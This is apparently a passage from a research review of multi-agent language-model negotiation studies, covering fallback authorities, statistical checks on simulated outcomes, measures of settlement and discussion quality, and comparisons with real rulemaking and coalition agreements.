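Experiments with people provide weaker evidence about agents than about people. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues studied AI mediation in human groups. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares disputes between human sellers and an AI buyer with no mediator, an AI mediator or a human mediator. In the AI-mediated conversations, a smaller model monitors the exchange and determines when to intervene, and a larger one writes the message. The same comparison, with a single-text condition added, would be useful in negotiations where every party is a language model.

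### What happens when an authority decides

Of the methods below, only Andric's digest was part of an experiment in which an authority would settle the issues left open. The other method with evidence from that setting is his ledger, which did produce agreement.

| Study | What it changes | Fallback | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali, unanimity | Rule | Fixed payoffs | Fewer deals, but none that harm a group |
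| Ali, gain counts | Information | Fixed payoffs | Many more deals that benefit everyone |
| Andric, digest | Information | Authority decides | None |
| *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, priorities | Information | No sale | No consistent change |
| *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, trade plan | Instruction | No sale | No improvement |
| *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* | Instruction | Each party's alternative | Large increase |
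| Zhu and colleagues | Instruction and private notes | Each party's alternative | Depends on the model |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Procedure | Players act for themselves | More cooperation |
| Liu and colleagues, *ProMediate* | Procedure | No authority | Positions move somewhat closer |
| *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* | Procedure | Litigation, scored as a risk | Unknown without an unmediated comparison |

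The missing authority matters most for Ali's results, because the value of a veto depends on what happens after it. The second representative could safely reject 33 points because a failed vote guaranteed its group 42. If an authority would have imposed the offered plan anyway, the representative would have gained nothing by voting no.

An unpredictable authority can also make good compromises disappear. Suppose that after a failed vote it would impose either the requested plan or the offered one, with equal odds. The first group would then expect (51 + 77)/2 = 64 points, the second 45.5 and the third 65.5. Groups that care only about the average would compare each plan with these figures:

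| Plan | Groups that beat the fixed fallback | Groups that beat the expected ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, 51–58–60 | 3 | 1 |
| Offered, 77–33–71 | 2 | 2 |
| Other compromise, 57–47–50 | 3 | 1 |

No plan on the list now benefits all three groups, and showing the proposer an accurate count would only confirm that it should wait. If the authority gives no hint of its ruling, nobody can work out the count, and each party may assume the ruling will favor it, as Dickinson's students tended to do.

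An authority that wants a settlement could fix this by announcing its ruling in advance. The parties could then compare each draft with the ruling, and a program could count how many of them the draft would leave better off than the ruling would. The ruling would also have to be worse for every party than some deal they could reach. Under Secretary Kent did part of this when he listed the concessions his department might take back.

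## Judging the settlements that result

Counting agreements doesn't distinguish good settlements from bad ones, and whether a settlement is good depends on why someone is running the agents. A researcher who simulates a committee wants it to fail about as often as real committees do. A client whose agent negotiates for them wants a better result than the fallback. If the agents decide something together, it matters who bears the burden of the decision and whether the discussion influenced it.

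### Simulations that always end the same way

Andric screens his simulations for outcomes that are too uniform to be believable. He argues that multi-party negotiations do not all end the same way in any documented setting. A simulation therefore fails his check if nearly all its runs end the same way, whether in authority decisions or in compromise.

Fifteen failures in 15 runs don't prove that the true failure rate is 100%, so he calculates how low it could reasonably be. He uses the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small sample. If a share *p* of *n* runs ended in a given way, the lower end of the 95% interval is

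[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 and *z*² is about 3.84. When every run ends the same way, *p* is 1 and the formula reduces to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For 15 failures in 15 runs, that gives 15/18.84, or 0.80. For all 135 runs with provider reasoning, it gives 135/138.84, or 0.97.

The result in a single cell could therefore come from agents that settle one negotiation in five, since such agents would fail all 15 runs about 3.5% of the time. The pooled figure is compatible only with much lower settlement rates, but pooling assumes that the three models and three scenarios share one failure rate.

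#### How often people fail to agree

Andric compares these bounds with human behaviour. He cites an average rejection rate of about 16% in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. He also says that negotiated rulemaking reaches full consensus in roughly a third of proceedings, citing Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) and a 2000 article by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin.

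The figure of a third is uncertain. By the end of 1996, US agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings, of which 35 had produced final rules, 13 had been abandoned and 19 were pending. These counts show whether a rule was issued, not whether the committee reached consensus, and an agency can write a rule after its committee fails. An earlier study by Kerwin and Langbein covered eight negotiations at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), seven of which concluded successfully, though the eight may not have been typical. The human failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about an eighth to two-thirds. Even two-thirds is below 80%, so Andric's comparison still holds.

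It's harder to say whether these are the right people to compare the agents with. Players of the ultimatum game deal with a single offer and lose everything by rejecting it, whereas Andric's agents lose nothing by failing to agree. Rulemaking committees do have an authority to fall back on, but their members can talk between sessions, and agencies that have a choice tend to convene committees where they expect them to succeed. In laboratory bargaining with an arbitrator, where failing to agree also loses the pair nothing, about half the pairs fail, which is still well short of 80%.

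A more basic problem is that all these rates average over many disputes or many pairs of people, whereas each of Andric's cells repeats one dispute 15 times with the same briefs. Some disputes might fail every time with human negotiators too, because no text satisfies everybody's red lines. If two-thirds of rulemakings fail, every committee could have a one-in-three chance of success, or a third of them could be certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail.

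To find out what is plausible for this dispute, a researcher would have to give the same briefs to many groups of people, as teachers do in classroom negotiation exercises. Andric acknowledges that his screen can only rule simulations out, and that validating a simulation would require matched human runs.

#### The ledger runs

The ledger fails the check in the opposite direction, because agents compromise too often with it. Gemini's agents compromised in 42 of 45 runs with a ledger, so the lower bound on their compromise rate is 0.82.

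That verdict fits some models better than others. The table applies the same formula, with its upper end, to all the agreements each model reached with a ledger.

| Model, with the ledger | Agreements in 45 runs | 95% interval for the agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 43 | 85–99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41 | 79–96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | 57–82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 41–69% |

GPT-5.2's agents sometimes settle and sometimes don't, so their overall settlement rate wouldn't disqualify them. GPT-4.1's agents settle more often, but their rate is also well below 100%.

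Passing the check is weak evidence, however, because a program that tossed a coin to choose between compromise and an authority decision would also pass. In a useful simulation, outcomes should also depend on the dispute. For example, negotiations should fail more often when one party's brief is less flexible. This happened in Gemini's ledger runs, even though their usual agreement rate is implausibly high.

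### Agents that bargain for a client

To tell whether a settlement is better than the fallback, a client needs a value for each. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted a classroom exercise that supplies these values. Six parties negotiate five issues in a project such as an airport. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. As in Sarker and colleagues' five-party games, each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total score, which it normally receives if the talks fail.

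A deal passes if it clears the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder. Only about 55 of the 720 deals pass, so the agents have to look for one.

With the best prompt, GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, found a passing deal in 81% of games, but the deal cleared all six minimums in only 33%. Another 48% of games counted as successes although one party had failed to clear its minimum, and that party's client would have done at least as well if the talks had collapsed.

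The scores also show mistakes that an agreement rate would miss. Depending on the prompt, 19% to 27% of GPT-3.5's proposals were worth less than its own minimum, compared with less than 4% of GPT-4's. When the two models negotiated in the same group, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 did in the same role. Both models are now several generations old, but a client could still face this disadvantage if its agent runs on a weaker model than its opponents' agents do.

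#### A worked example

Suppose the parties in Andric's trading-limits case could assign points to each outcome and estimate what the regulator would decide. The numbers below are invented.

| Party | Expected ruling | Deal A | Gain or loss | Deal B | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Markets Authority | 60 | 65 | +5 | 70 | +10 |
| Continental Bank | 45 | 60 | +15 | 50 | +5 |
| Apex Financial | 40 | 55 | +15 | 45 | +5 |
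| Financial Industry Council | 50 | 65 | +15 | 55 | +5 |
| Public Interest Alliance | 55 | 35 | −20 | 60 | +5 |
| Total | 250 | 280 | +30 | 280 | +30 |

Both deals raise the total by 30 points, and both could count as compromises under Andric's labelling rule. The Alliance's agent should accept Deal B but refuse Deal A, even if it is the only agent still objecting. Continental's agent does better under either deal than under the ruling. If it settles for Deal B when it could have had Deal A, its client gets 10 points less.

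The client should judge the agent by what the agent could have expected at the time. An agent that turns down Deal A for the Alliance has made a sound choice, even if the regulator then issues a ruling worth only 30.

Beating the fallback is also too low a standard while talks continue. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a trap called a "poison pill". One player offers another a package that combines a shared goal worth 30 points to each of them with a commitment that takes 25 points from the second player. Accepting leaves the second player 5 points better off than no deal. But the first player wants the shared goal too, so the second could refuse the package and later agree on the goal alone, for the full 30.

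For some clients, the best result is no deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues include a version in which one party receives more than 100 points if the talks fail, while any deal is worth at most 100 points to each party. An agent representing this party serves its client by preventing a deal, however bad that is for the other five parties.

### Decisions by a group of agents

When agents decide something together, their agreement may mean only that most of them copied one member. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the discussion separately from its result. The agents debate questions about city planning and politics for up to five rounds, and each states its position on a scale from −2 to 2. If they don't reach consensus, a moderator picks the final answer, so this experiment also falls back on an authority.

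Four measures describe the discussion:

- Engagement is higher when agents change their positions and give good reasons for doing so.
- Responsiveness is higher when those changes bring an agent closer to what the others said in the previous round.
- Influence asymmetry is higher when the others mostly move towards one agent.
- Balance is higher when disagreement shrinks gradually.

If the spread of positions falls from 1.6 to 0.4 over five rounds, by 0.3 from each round to the next, the largest single drop is a quarter of the total and balance is 0.75. If the whole drop happens at once, balance is 0. A sudden drop scores low because the group may have adopted one view without arguing about it. Swings back and forth also lower the score.

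Two more measures of the result are whether any agent would still prefer to change its final position and how much the agents' satisfaction changes on average. The average can rise even when one agent loses. Deal A in the table brings an average gain of 6 points, although the Alliance loses 20. The smallest individual gain is more informative here, since it is −20 for Deal A and +5 for Deal B. It would also have been negative for every majority deal in Ali's experiment that left one group worse off.

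Pitre and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two debates. Whether a debate reached consensus predicted their choice only 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four discussion measures together predicted it 70% to 75% of the time. Some of that success comes from the study's design, because the researchers told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence.

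The results on multiple-choice questions are more convincing because those questions have correct answers. When most agents started with a wrong answer, 74% of debates with high discussion scores ended with the right one, compared with 40% of debates with low scores.

A group can be satisfied without having had a good discussion. Groups of copies of one model scored higher than mixed groups on satisfaction (0.56 against 0.35) but lower on balance (0.12 against 0.20). All of Andric's groups consist of copies of one model, so even if his agents were happy with their compromises, we could infer little from that about how they reached them.

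The measures also assume that no agent outranks another. In a group that includes a regulator, high influence asymmetry might not indicate deference.

#### What human committees report

Research on rulemaking has found a similar gap between satisfaction and other signs of quality. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarises interviews with participants in EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated a rule reported more learning, better rules and higher satisfaction than those who had used the conventional procedure. The interviews can't establish whether the rules were in fact better. Smaller and poorer groups also found it disproportionately costly to take part, though this didn't seem to give richer parties undue influence over the outcome.

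Other evidence is less favourable. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found inequality in the outcomes of both procedures, and possibly more in negotiated rules. Coglianese found that 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules ended up in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. Freeman and Langbein note that his methods are controversial, but if he is right, a committee can reach consensus and still leave much conflict unresolved.

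### Comparisons with real agreements

One way to test a simulated settlement is to compare it with the agreement real parties signed. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, did this for the coalition that formed the Flemish government in 2019. They trained a separate version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on each party's election manifesto. The largest party's version also played the formateur, who leads the coalition talks, and drafted an agreement that the simulated parties refined over four rounds.

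Another model then compared 2,629 provisions from three simulations with the actual 2019 agreement. It classified 9.9% as present, 35.9% as present in altered form and 54.2% as absent. The absent share was highest, at 75.4%, among provisions that the agents had invented during the talks.

There was a match of some kind for 46% of the provisions, but it's hard to know how much the negotiation contributed to that figure. The real agreement also drew on the parties' manifestos, so promises picked at random from them would match some of it too. Van Mulders and colleagues don't report how often that would happen. Provisions combining several parties' positions had at least a partial match in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for provisions taken intact from a manifesto. This is the best sign that bargaining added something, but the difference is small and depends on labels that no human expert has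 checked.

The agents may also have had help, because the researchers took the list of 22 policy topics from the real agreement, and its text could have been in the training data for Gemma 3, which was released years later. The researchers also chose three parties that went on to govern together, so the simulation can't show whether agents fail to agree when real parties fail.

A larger set of cases would help with this last problem. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024) introduces a dataset that pairs party statements from several European countries with the outcomes of their coalition agreements.

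Benac and colleagues' benchmark resembles a real settlement less than its title suggests. Its "real" data are position papers from simulated climate talks in which participants played countries. A language-model pipeline turned the papers into games with 22 players and 45 goals. Planning algorithms, rather than language-model agents, then played the games, and the researchers compared the results with what the players would have got by acting alone.

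One algorithm raised the players' total payoff by about 27 points and another lowered it by about 83, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. Players accepted only deals that looked good by the algorithm's estimate, so mistaken estimates can apparently lead a group to sign deals that leave it worse off than not negotiating.

A stricter test would use committees that finished their work after the model's training data ended, including some that failed. The agents would see each member's opening position but not the result. Researchers could check whether the agents agreed where the people did, and on which issues. The Department of Education's committees would suit this test well. Its student-loan committee failed because of a single negotiator, and a simulation that always fails or always compromises would get some of the committees' outcomes wrong.

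### When the authority should decide

A settlement can pass all these tests and still be worse than an authority's decision if it harms people who weren't in the talks. In Andric's electricity scenario, for example, none of the parties represents ordinary households.

Suppose the four parties negotiating before the authority agree to cut power to residential districts first. Each gains 10 points over its fallback, the authority's expected ruling, which would have spread the cuts more widely. Households lose 100 points in total, even though the discussion may have been responsive and balanced. Requiring unanimity wouldn't protect the households because they have no vote. Using a mediator or counting how many parties gain would only help the four reach this deal sooner. If the authority also has a duty to the households, it should reject the deal and decide itself.

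Critics raise the same concern about negotiated rulemaking. According to Freeman and Langbein, these critics argue that no single interest on a committee can represent the average voter or consumer, and that an agency can steer the result by choosing the members. Defenders reply that anyone the rule would significantly affect can apply for a seat, and that the agency must still put the agreed text out for public comment, so people who weren't on the committee can object before the rule takes effect.

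An authority's decision helps absent people only if the authority takes them into account. A regulator close to the industry could order the same residential cuts on its own. In the EPA interviews, the agency was about equally responsive to the interested parties under both procedures, so having the agency decide instead of the committee may not change whom the decision favours.

The authority could instead let the parties negotiate and then review their agreement for its effect on everyone else. An experimenter could add such a review to Andric's protocol and plant a deal that benefits every party while harming an absent group. An especially useful comparison would be between a regulator agent that had helped negotiate the deal and one that saw only the final text, because the first might be less likely to reject its own compromise.
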